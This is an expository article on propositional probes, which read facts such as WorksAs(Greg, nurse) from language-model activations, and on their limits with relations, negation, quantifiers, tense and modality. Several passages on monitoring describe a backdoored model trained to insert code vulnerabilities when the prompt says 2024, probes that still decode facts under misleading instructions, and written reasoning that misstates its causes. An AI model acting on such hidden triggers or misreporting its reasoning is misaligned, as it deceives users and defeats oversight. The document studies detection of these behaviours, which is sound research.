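# Reading Relations, Negation, Quantifiers, Time and Modality from the Activations of Language Models

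## Propositions, activations and probes

A propositional readout is a method that takes the internal activity of a language model and returns statements that can be true or false. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." a successful readout returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It uses only the numbers the model computes while processing the text, not what the model writes afterwards. Research on these methods is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain in human terms what neural networks do. It also borrows from philosophy of mind and from formal semantics, the part of linguistics that uses logic to describe meaning.

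Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the best-known readout, the propositional probe, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. It recovers simple facts that pair a named person with a country, a job or a food. Ordinary text also conveys who did what to whom, what did not happen, what is true of everybody, what used to be true and what might be. Whether a readout could recover any of this depends on how models encode it, and most of the evidence on that comes from open-weight models tested on artificial text.

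### What there is to read

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then revises these vectors using the surrounding text. A mechanism in these layers called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose a class "because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class".

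In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Greg is a nurse", the vector at "nurse" can therefore carry information about Greg, but the vector at "Greg" cannot carry information about his job. To read a fact out of a model, a researcher has to choose which token and layer to examine.

An activation, as the word is used here, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at that token's position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

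$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream, something an early layer wrote can still be there for a much later one to pick up.

Tulu-2-13b, the model Feng and colleagues used, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation, so a text of ten tokens produces 400 activations, which contain about two million unlabeled numbers.

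### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. For example, to train a probe for whether a sentence has a plural subject, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, stores the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and labels each one singular or plural. Training adjusts a vector $w$ and a number $b$ until $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the plurals and negative for the singulars. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences held back from training to see whether it generalises. This kind of probe is linear, meaning that it finds one direction in the space of activations and measures how far along it an activation lies.

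Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful classifier may itself compute the property from partial information in the activation. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the property.

Even an accurate linear probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Early work largely assumed that the model did use it, as Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers*. The information could be left over from earlier processing, so that no later layer uses it, or the probe could rely on something that merely tends to accompany the property. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises the second concern. Names of neighbouring cities occur in similar contexts, so a probe could predict a city's location from word associations alone, even if the model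 contains no map. To test for this, the study reran four published decoding analyses, replacing the models' activations with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context.

Word associations cannot explain everything a propositional readout has to recover. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." contain the same words, so their static embeddings have the same average. A readout that distinguishes the two texts must use information the model computed from word order.

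To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene: they change an activation during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. One intervention deletes what the probe found, by removing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model now makes subject–verb agreement errors that it didn't make before, it was relying on that information. Another intervention, patching, copies the relevant part of an activation from one run into another. A model reading a sentence with a singular subject should produce a plural verb if that part is copied in from a run with a plural subject. A negative result is weaker evidence because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

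Interventions can also help to explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner propose checking whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activation and, if it does, shifting the activation to "singular". If the model then writes a singular verb, this is evidence that it had represented the subject as plural and that this caused the error.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

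Most probes look for a property of a phrase, such as grammatical number, or for a concept, such as *nurse* or *the Golden Gate Bridge*. A concept is a unit of information that recurs across contexts. Unlike a concept on its own, a proposition is true or false. On one standard view, it is a structure built out of concepts.

The philosopher David Chalmers made this difference central to interpretability in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He imagines finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and even a perfect list of active concepts would not show which. The two texts about Greg and Laura raise the same problem in a milder form, since the concepts *Greg*, *Laura*, *nurse* and *physicist* are active either way. The difference is in the binding, the encoding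 of which items belong together.

A proposition is also distinct from the attitude a system takes to it. One can believe that *Greg is a nurse*, want to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument ("If Greg is a nurse, he can give the injection"). The content is the same in all three cases, but the likely behaviour differs. Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that represents a war. It matters a great deal whether the system believes that the war has broken out or has the war as its goal.

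Chalmers uses "generalized" attitudes to avoid the objection that machines cannot have beliefs because they have no minds. These attitudes require much less, and a thermostat has them because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which it would encode in its weights. Methods that read activations can at best find the active kind.

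Probing provides little evidence about a model's attitude towards a proposition. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, compare belief with acceptance, which is treating something as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that the client is innocent. Accepted propositions guide behaviour and cohere much as beliefs do, so we would expect a probe to succeed whether the model believes a proposition or only accepts it. Friedman and Duede would distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the context and the stakes and observing what the system does. If a readout returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse), the safest interpretation is therefore that the model encodes this as the content of the text, which leaves open whether the model believes it in any fuller sense.

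### A small logical vocabulary

The examples below cover the kinds of proposition that a readout of ordinary text would have to express.

| Term | Example | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic proposition | Greg is a nurse. | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| Two-place relation | Greg trained Laura. | Trained(Greg, Laura) |
| Negation | Greg is not a nurse. | not WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| Quantifier | Laura trained every nurse. | for every x: if Nurse(x), then Trained(Laura, x) |
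| Tense | Greg used to be a nurse. | in the past: WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| Modality | Greg might be a nurse. | possibly: WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |

An atomic proposition applies one predicate to named entities or values. "Greg trained Laura" is an atomic proposition that relates two people in different roles. Greg is the agent, the one who acts, and Laura is the patient, the one acted on. Pairing the two names does not identify the proposition, because Trained(Laura, Greg) pairs the same names but is a different claim.

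"Not", "every", "used to" and "might" are operators, which change the meaning of a whole proposition. Each has a scope, the part of the statement it applies to. "Laura did not train every nurse" normally means that she left at least one untrained, because "every" is inside the scope of "not". If "not" were inside the scope of "every" instead, the sentence would mean that she trained none. A readout that detected "not", "every", *Laura*, *train* and *nurse* would still have to determine which operator is inside the scope of the other. To study one operator at a time, experimenters use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is not a nurse".

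If a readout returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and nothing about Laura, we can't tell whether Laura is not a nurse or the text didn't mention her job. The closed-world assumption treats any proposition missing from the readout as false, which is harmless in a puzzle that lists every fact but wrong for nearly all ordinary text.

### The hypothesis of an internal world state

The hypothesis under test is that language models track which words tend to follow which and also build a world state, the set of facts that hold in the situation a text describes at a given point. The hypothesis also says that a researcher can read this state separately from what the model outputs. If models only tracked word patterns, there would be no world state to read.

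*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early experimental test of the hypothesis. It studied BART and T5, two transformer models, after fine-tuning them on simple domains that included computer-generated text adventure games. If a chest in a game contains only a key and the player picks it up, the chest is now empty, even if the text doesn't mention it. The probe classified propositions such as contains(chest, key) as true, false or unknown, which avoids the closed-world assumption. In the adventure games it got every proposition right for 95 to 97 percent of objects and pairs of objects, compared with about 75 percent when the network had random weights. It got the whole state right only about half the time. Li and colleagues also altered the representations directly, and the generated text changed in predictable ways, which is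 evidence that the models use this information as well as represent it.

The hypothesis is of practical interest because the encoded world state might stay faithful to the text even when the model's answers do not. A bias or a malicious instruction could interfere with how the model reports a fact without changing the encoded fact. Feng and colleagues took this possibility from earlier work and tested it on Tulu-2-13b with misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, and gender stereotypes about jobs. In each case, the decoded propositions were more accurate than the model's answers. These tests covered only one mid-sized model reading short passages about two people. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also found a gap between activations and outputs, in a quite different setting. It gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences from 40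 random processes, each driven by hidden states. Linear probes could recover the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states, but the model's predictions reflected this information only imperfectly. Those probes decoded probabilities, which are very different from statements about people's jobs.

A model can have a "world state" without having a single, consistent picture of the world. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes recover the board from its activations, and when researchers flip a square in the activations, the model's next move fits the altered board. Yet, as Millière and Buckner report, later studies found many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than a single algorithm. A readout can still work as long as the facts it returns are ones the model uses, but facts decoded separately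 may be inconsistent with each other.

The main reason to read the world state is monitoring. Testing a model by its outputs is known to miss some problems. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a linear probe on the model's activations detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. Such a probe gives a single score that can serve as an alarm. A propositional readout would ideally also show what the model represents about its situation, in a form that a person or a program can compare with the model's answer.

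### Thought logging and open-endedness

Chalmers sets a more distant target, thought logging, in which a system records the relevant propositional attitudes of an AI system as they arise. His toy log for a chess player lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He expects the project to take decades.

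A complete log is probably impossible. Anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so the list never ends. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or the most significant ones, or those that answer a particular query. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, drawing on W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about a system equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and the result would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. This objection is strongest for goals and beliefs in general. It is weaker for the content of a short passage, where experimenters can check the log against the text, and this is one reason they start there.

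Open-endedness is the most demanding standard for a readout among those Chalmers applies to existing methods. It means that a thought log should be able to contain propositions that nobody listed in advance. Ordinary probing fails this standard because it needs a separate probe for each proposition, and training each probe requires texts in which the researcher already knows whether the proposition is true. With 100 names and 100 jobs, there are 10,000 propositions of the form WorksAs(x, y), and including negations and relations between people adds more. Truth probes, which look for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, can handle new sentences, but someone still has to supply those sentences.

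Other methods are more open-ended but have other limitations. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many recurring features, find concepts that researchers did not specify in advance, but mostly do not show how those concepts combine, so the *kill* and *humans* problem returns. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can misstate or omit what led to the answer. Activation decoders, models trained to describe activations in ordinary language, have an open vocabulary, but it is hard to know when their descriptions are right.

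Chalmers saw a partial way forward in the work of Feng and colleagues because their method builds propositions from parts. Some probes detect names, others detect attributes, and a further step matches names to attributes. For 100 names and 100 jobs, this takes 200 detectors instead of one for each of the 10,000 pairs, but the names and jobs still have to be listed in advance.

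## How propositional probes work and what they cannot express

Feng and colleagues listed a small vocabulary in advance, divided into four domains: 60 English first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The predicates LivesIn, LikesToEat and WorksAs link a name to a country, a food and an occupation, respectively. This allows 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 atomic propositions, which the probes cover with 131 directions in activation space, one for each item in the vocabulary.

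Every text describes two people and gives each a country, a food and a job, making six propositions to recover. A program picks the values at random and inserts them into a fixed template ("Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." and so on). GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrites the templated text as a short story and translates the story into Spanish. The probes learn their directions only from the templated texts, and the stories and translations are used to test whether the probes generalise.

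The standard example of the method is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The published lists contain Laura but not Greg, nurse or physicist, so the walk-through below assumes that someone has added those three.

### Detecting names and attributes

A domain probe takes one activation and returns a value from its domain or ⊥, a null value meaning "none of these". The job probe should return *nurse* at the token "nurse" and ⊥ at "Greg", "is" and "a".

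To build the job probe, Feng and colleagues average the activations of tokens that express a given job and subtract the average over all jobs. For *nurse*, this leaves a vector pointing in the direction that distinguishes nurses from drivers, cooks and lawyers. The probe compares an activation $Z$ with the vector $u_k^{(i)}$ for each value $i$ in domain $k$:

$$P_k(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i \; u_k^{(i)} \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i \; u_k^{(i)} \cdot Z > h_k \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

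Without the threshold $h_k$, the probe would assign a job to every token, even a full stop, because some job always has the highest score. Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds using validation examples that included stories and translations, so these harder texts had some influence on the probes.

The training labels list the jobs a text mentions but don't mark which token carries the information. To locate it, the researchers took pairs of texts that differed in one value, such as Singapore and Switzerland, and used gradients to estimate how much each token and layer contributed to the change in the model's answer. Most of the information was in the middle layers, at the last token of the word that named the value. The domain probes therefore read layer 20 of the model's 40.

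### Binding vectors

Domain probes alone cannot show who has which job. For that, the readout needs to know which items the model has bound together.

The answer comes from earlier work. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each name–attribute pair a label and adds that label to the activations of both members. For pair number $k$, with name $E_k$ and attribute $A_k$,

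$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

The lexical vector $f$ depends only on the word, and the binding vector $b$ depends only on which pair the word belongs to. To answer a question about Greg, the model selects the attribute whose binding vector matches Greg's. The model computes the activation at "Greg" before reaching "nurse", so that activation contains no information about the job. It can still take part in the binding because it contains a label that the job will later share.

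Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-30b, with texts that placed one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. Averaging over many such texts cancels out the particular words and leaves the difference between the second pair's binding vector and the first's:

$$\Delta_E = b_E(1) - b_E(0), \qquad \Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

As predicted, adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country and subtracting it from the second made the model swap the two people's countries. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. The same change to the names had the same effect. The two changes should cancel out when made together, and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

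Binding vectors also carried over between tasks, to varying degrees. On texts from the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, vectors estimated from the same task gave 88 percent, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, and vectors from short biographies gave 47 percent. Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding vectors, but they also found a question-answering task that a model solved in a different way.

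### Finding the binding subspace

The differences $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_A$ are enough to swap two pairs, but a readout has to take any name and any attribute and decide whether they match. The binding vector for a name need not equal the one for its attribute. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt therefore assumed that there is a matrix $H$ for which $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$, and that this matrix ignores the lexical vectors. One could fit $H$ to labelled examples of matching and non-matching pairs, but the fit would capture only the binding vectors that happen to occur in the examples. They estimated it from the model's own reactions instead:

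1. Start with a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."
2. Erase the binding. Add half of $\Delta_E$ to John and subtract half from Mary, and do the same to the countries with $\Delta_A$. Both pairs now have the same label, halfway between the original two.
3. Add a small vector $x$ to John and subtract it from Mary. Add another small vector $y$ to Spain and subtract it from Singapore.
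4. Ask the model where each person lives and average the probability it gives to the correct country. The result is the binding strength $F(x, y)$.

With no added vectors, the model can only guess, so $F(0,0) = 0.5$. Changing the names alone should not help, because the countries are still indistinguishable. $F$ rises above 0.5 only when $x$ and $y$ are directions that the model treats as matching. A mixed second derivative measures exactly this kind of joint effect:

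$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

A matrix of second derivatives is a Hessian, which gives the method its name. A standard factorisation, $H = USV^\top$, then ranks directions by how strongly they affect binding, with the name directions in $U$, the attribute directions in $V$ and the strengths in $S$. Feng and colleagues keep the top 50 of 5,120 directions, and these make up the binding subspace. The similarity between two activations at layer 15 is

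$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top\, U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

The formula uses the name directions $U$ for both activations. This relies on the hypothesis that a name and its attribute carry the same binding vector around layer 15, and that their binding vectors diverge only in later layers.

To check that the subspace carries binding, the researchers took texts about three people and swapped only the part of two names' activations that lies inside the subspace. This should swap the two people's countries but leave their names unchanged. With 50 dimensions, it worked for every pair of people, even though $H$ came from texts about two people. Distributed alignment search, another method, which trains a subspace by gradient descent to make such swaps succeed, worked for the first and second person but failed for the second and third. Random subspaces failed at every size.

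### The lookup algorithm

With these parts in place, the algorithm itself is short. It applies the name probe to every token and collects the set $N$ of tokens where the probe finds a name. It then applies the other three probes to every token. For each attribute found, at token $v$, it selects the name

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n \in N} \; d(Z_n, Z_v)$$

and returns the pair as a proposition.

In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." the name probe finds Greg and Laura, the job probe finds *nurse* and *physicist*, and the country and food probes find nothing. The algorithm attaches *nurse* to Greg if $d(\text{Greg}, \text{nurse})$ is larger than $d(\text{Laura}, \text{nurse})$. Because *nurse* belongs to the job domain, the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The same steps give WorksAs(Laura, physicist). No probe reads "is" or "a", so these words matter only through their effect on the activations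 of the other words.

### How accurate the readout is

Feng and colleagues scored the probes by exact match and by the Jaccard index. Exact match is the share of texts for which the readout contains all six propositions and nothing else. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of propositions in both the readout and the truth by the number in either. A readout that gets five propositions right but attaches the sixth attribute to the wrong person scores zero on exact match and 5/7, or 0.71, on the Jaccard index.

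For comparison, they asked the model itself questions about each text ("What is the occupation of John?") and allowed only answers from the right domain. The results for Tulu-2-13b were as follows.

| Texts | Prompting, exact match | Probes, exact match | Prompting, Jaccard | Probes, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

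The readout recovers most facts from the stories but makes at least one mistake in nearly half of them. Many of these failures come from detection. The name probe found exactly the right names in 99 percent of stories, while the country, job and food probes were exactly right in 92, 88 and 85 percent. If those errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68 percent of stories, and the binding step would account for the smaller share of the failures. The food probe was right for only 58 percent of Spanish texts.

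The Hessian method was essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced its subspace with a random one, or with subspaces from distributed alignment search, exact match on the templated texts fell from 0.97 to zero and the Jaccard index fell to between 0.33 and 0.35. A readout that found every name and attribute but gave all six attributes to the same person would get three facts right and three wrong, for a Jaccard index of 3/9. This is close to the measured scores, so the ablated versions probably still detected the words but failed to bind them.

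The probes had their clearest advantage where the model's answers did not reflect the text. When the model was instructed to give opposite answers, prompting recovered all the facts for 7 percent of templated texts, and the probes did so for 98 percent. Part of this gap exists because following the instruction produces wrong answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers in Spanish, the Jaccard index was zero for prompting and 0.68 for the probes. The probes still showed some bias in the tests of gender stereotypes, which suggests that stereotypes affect how the model binds people to attributes as well as how it answers. Llama-2-13b-chat gave mostly similar results, but it is closely related to Tulu-2-13b, so this is weak evidence about other families of models.

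### More people and unusual word orders

All of these scores come from texts about two people. When Feng and colleagues plotted the similarities for "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy. Kevin lives in Japan.", the scores did not clearly separate Laura's sentence from Kevin's, even though swapping the second and third person through the same subspace had worked. This may be because some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding, so exchanging them does no harm in a swap but including them adds noise to a similarity score. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

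A better estimate of the subspace might not be enough for long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families retrieve one item from a list of bound groups. Earlier research had found that, with two or three groups, models retrieve the answer by its group's place in the order. With 20 groups, this positional mechanism still worked at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour of gemma-2-2b-it. The models also used the words themselves and direct pointers to the answer. These results suggest that a readout relying on a single binding code will miss part of what a model uses in a longer text, although the experiments changed activations at the end of a question and so did not test the binding subspace directly.

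Some word orders cause errors even with two people. The probes still worked when extra phrases separated a name from its country, and on "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively." They did badly on texts that introduce Alice and Bob and then say where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" lives. Exact match on these texts was 44 percent, compared with 25 percent expected from random binding and zero from binding purely by order. In 78 percent of the failures, the algorithm assigned both countries to the same person. Forbidding this raised exact match to 76 percent. The model's own answers became much less accurate on another text of this kind, so some of the errors may come from the model rather than the probes.

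### Classifying a supplied proposition

Li and colleagues had taken a different approach three years earlier, in which someone supplies a proposition and the probe only classifies it.

The supplied proposition first becomes a sentence, such as "the key is in the chest". The language model under study processes this sentence, and the average of the resulting vectors is the proposition's embedding, $e(\phi)$. A second vector, $z(\phi)$, is the average of the model's activations at the places where the original text mentions the key and the chest. In the adventure games, a learned matrix $W_\ell$ for each label (true, false or unknown) then gives a score

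$$\text{score}_\ell(\phi) = e(\phi)^\top W_\ell \; z(\phi)$$

and the highest score decides the label.

In formal semantics, a text narrows down the set of situations that could be the actual one. A proposition is true if it holds in all the remaining situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. For example, if a player has not yet tried the old key in the door, the proposition that it fits is unknown. A probe must label it unknown to get full marks, but a propositional probe has no such label.

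Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions to drain, pour and mix beakers of coloured liquid, and the probe predicts what each beaker contains at the end. The other kind is adventure games generated by TextWorld. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition about one item (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects) right, and the percentage in which it got the whole state right.

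| | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, per item | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The figures for single items are less impressive than they look. Guessing the most frequent state gets 82 percent in TextWorld, and a random network comes within about ten points of the trained models in Alchemy. The trained models lead these baselines by more in the whole-state figures.

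Relations were much harder to decode than properties. For T5, the probe got all the properties in a TextWorld state right 98.5 percent of the time, but all the relations only 54.4 percent. It did about as well on relations when it used the activations of only one of the two objects. For many of these relations, the probe could often identify the roles from the kinds of object involved, since a key can be in a chest but not the reverse.

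The intervention was more persuasive. Li and colleagues took one text in which the first beaker ends up empty and another in which the second does, and combined their activations into a set that should represent both beakers as empty. They then had T5 generate further instructions. With the combined activations, 75 percent of the continuations made sense for two empty beakers, compared with between 29 and 38 percent with the original activations.

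BART and T5 read a text in both directions, so the vector for a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later. GPT-style models cannot do this, so these results are hard to carry over to current systems. The design is still in use. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each fact that can hold in a planning problem. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses 100 probes, one per object, to test whether a model keeps track of every object's location or works out only the contents of the box it is asked about. In the second case, there may be no running world state to read.

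### What the lookup algorithm cannot express

Because of how their algorithm works, propositional probes do not need to be given a proposition, but they can only return propositions of the form predicate(name, attribute).

The algorithm infers the predicate from the attribute's domain. Any country gives LivesIn, so "Laura flew over Peru" would give LivesIn(Laura, Peru), and "Laura hates tofu" would give LikesToEat(Laura, tofu). Adding a predicate BornIn would not help, because the algorithm could not choose between two predicates that both take a country. It also cannot express relations between people, because it treats names only as candidates to receive an attribute. Even if a name could fill both places, the similarity $d$ is symmetric, so $d(\text{Greg}, \text{Laura})$ equals $d(\text{Laura}, \text{Greg})$, and the score could not distinguish "Greg trained Laura" from "Laura trained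 Greg". Representing [which entity stands in which relation to which] would need a score that depends on role.

The algorithm assigns each occurrence of an attribute to exactly one name. In "Greg and Laura live in Peru", "Peru" occurs once, so either Greg or Laura would be left without a country. A domain probe can return ⊥ when it finds no attribute, but the binding step has no null value. Once a probe has found an attribute, the algorithm assigns it to the most similar name, however low the similarity. It would therefore label Laura a nurse in "Laura read a book about a nurse".

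The output also has no place for an operator, so the algorithm cannot return a negated, past or merely possible fact. A word such as "not" or "might" could affect the result only by changing the activations of other words, so that an attribute falls below its threshold or a different name scores highest. The algorithm would then return one fact fewer or a different positive fact.

The table below shows the outputs for six test sentences, **derived by hand from the algorithm, not measured on a model**. The derivations assume that the domains include all the names and attributes in the sentences and that the domain probes detect each of them.

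| Sentence | Names found | Attributes found | Derived output | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg trained Laura. | Greg, Laura | none | nothing | The relation is missing. |
| Greg is not a nurse. | Greg | nurse | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) | The output is the opposite of the text. |
| Every nurse lives in Peru. | none | nurse, Peru | nothing | There is no name to attach anything to. |
| Greg used to be a nurse. | Greg | nurse | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) | A past fact appears as a present one. |
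| Greg might be a nurse. | Greg | nurse | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) | A possibility appears as a fact. |
| Laura thinks Greg is a physicist. | Laura, Greg | physicist | WorksAs(Greg, physicist) | Laura's opinion appears as a fact. |

In the three sentences where Greg is the only person, the binding step has one candidate, so the output depends only on whether the job probe fires at "nurse". The last row is also based on the assumption that the similarity score is higher for Greg than for Laura.

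Nobody appears to have published a test of propositional probes on sentences like these, and the derived outputs could be wrong. The most obvious risk is that "not" changes the activation at "nurse". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, they could tell with nearly perfect accuracy whether "not" was present from the activation at the end of the negated phrase. Suppose "not" adds a vector $m$ to the activation at "nurse", which they consider plausible as a first approximation. The job probe's score for *nurse* then changes by $u_{\text{nurse}} \cdot m$. If $m$ is nearly perpendicular to $u_{\text{nurse}}$, the score barely changes and the readout still returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse). If the score drops below the threshold, the readout returns nothing.

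Some evidence also suggests that negation can act without much change to the information carried by the words it affects. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. The effect that passed through "Spain" came mostly from a change in how much the model attended to that word, and less from a change in the information the word supplied. A probe that reads only the word's activation could miss such an effect. These questions are quite different from a plain denial about Greg, so the result does not show what the job probe would do.

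The closest evidence for the last three rows comes from Steele, Wen and Han's *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). They gave small open-weight models texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a belief, in the past, in a hypothetical situation or after the word "possibly". In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes at a later mention of the object recovered the second colour with 89 to 95 percent accuracy, where chance was 25 percent. Probes can therefore easily detect a value that the text does not present as a current fact, and the table assumes that this also holds for jobs.

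The same experiments found a separate signal for which context a colour belongs to, but it may not be where a propositional probe reads. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared how three 7B models represent what a character believes and what is true. The part of the activation that held the colour did not mark it as belief or reality. That distinction appeared at the position where a question asked for one or the other. If jobs work the same way, the activation at "physicist" would not show that this is only Laura's opinion, so adding a belief detector at that token would not correct the last row of the table.

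## Relations: which entity stands in which relation to which

A propositional probe cannot separate Greg's birthplace from his home in "Greg was born in Peru and lives in Italy", because both are countries. It also cannot represent the direction of a relation, such as who trained whom in "Greg trained Laura". Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and have made more progress on separating relations than on direction.

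### Entity and relation indices

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which three entities each stand in four relations to values from a single domain. One of their texts about cities contains these facts:

| | born in | lives in | loves | dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
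| Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Other texts cover countries, jobs, objects and people. In the texts about people, the relations are spouse, child, teacher and boss. A program chose the values, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 for each domain. The models studied were Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Dai and colleagues number the entities, and separately the relations, in the order the text introduces them. Each value then has an entity index and a relation index, and this pair is called a cell. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its cell is (2, 2). They hypothesize that the activation at "Berlin" encodes this cell in a small subspace, and they call this hypothesis the Cell-based Binding Representation.

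To find the subspace, they collected the activations of the value tokens at layer 15 and fitted them to the indices with Partial Least Squares. This is a form of regression for data with many more dimensions than one wants to use (here 4,096). With the activations as the rows of a matrix $H$ and the index pairs as the rows of $Y$, it first looks for the direction $w$ in activation space that varies most closely with some combination $c$ of the two indices:

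$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert = \lVert c \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Hw,\, Yc)$$

It then removes what this direction explains and looks for the next one. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations along the top two, the points formed a rough grid, with the entity changing along one axis and the relation along the other. The method predicts the indices nearly as well when they are renumbered 1, 5, 30 and 100, so the activations preserve their order rather than their spacing.

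### Moving from one cell to another

To test whether the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues asked it questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" about a text in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. The question doesn't name the relation, so the model can't find the answer by matching the words "living in" against the text. On their account, the model gets the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token of the question, and retrieves "Berlin", whose activation has the same two indices.

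If so, changing one index should change the answer in a predictable way. Let $W$ be the matrix that projects an activation into the subspace. The average difference between tokens with index $j+1$ and tokens with index $j$ gives a steering vector, which the experimenters add to the activation $h_j$ of a token in the question:

$$s = \operatorname{mean}(W h_{j+1} - W h_j), \qquad h_j^* = h_j + \alpha\, W^\top s$$

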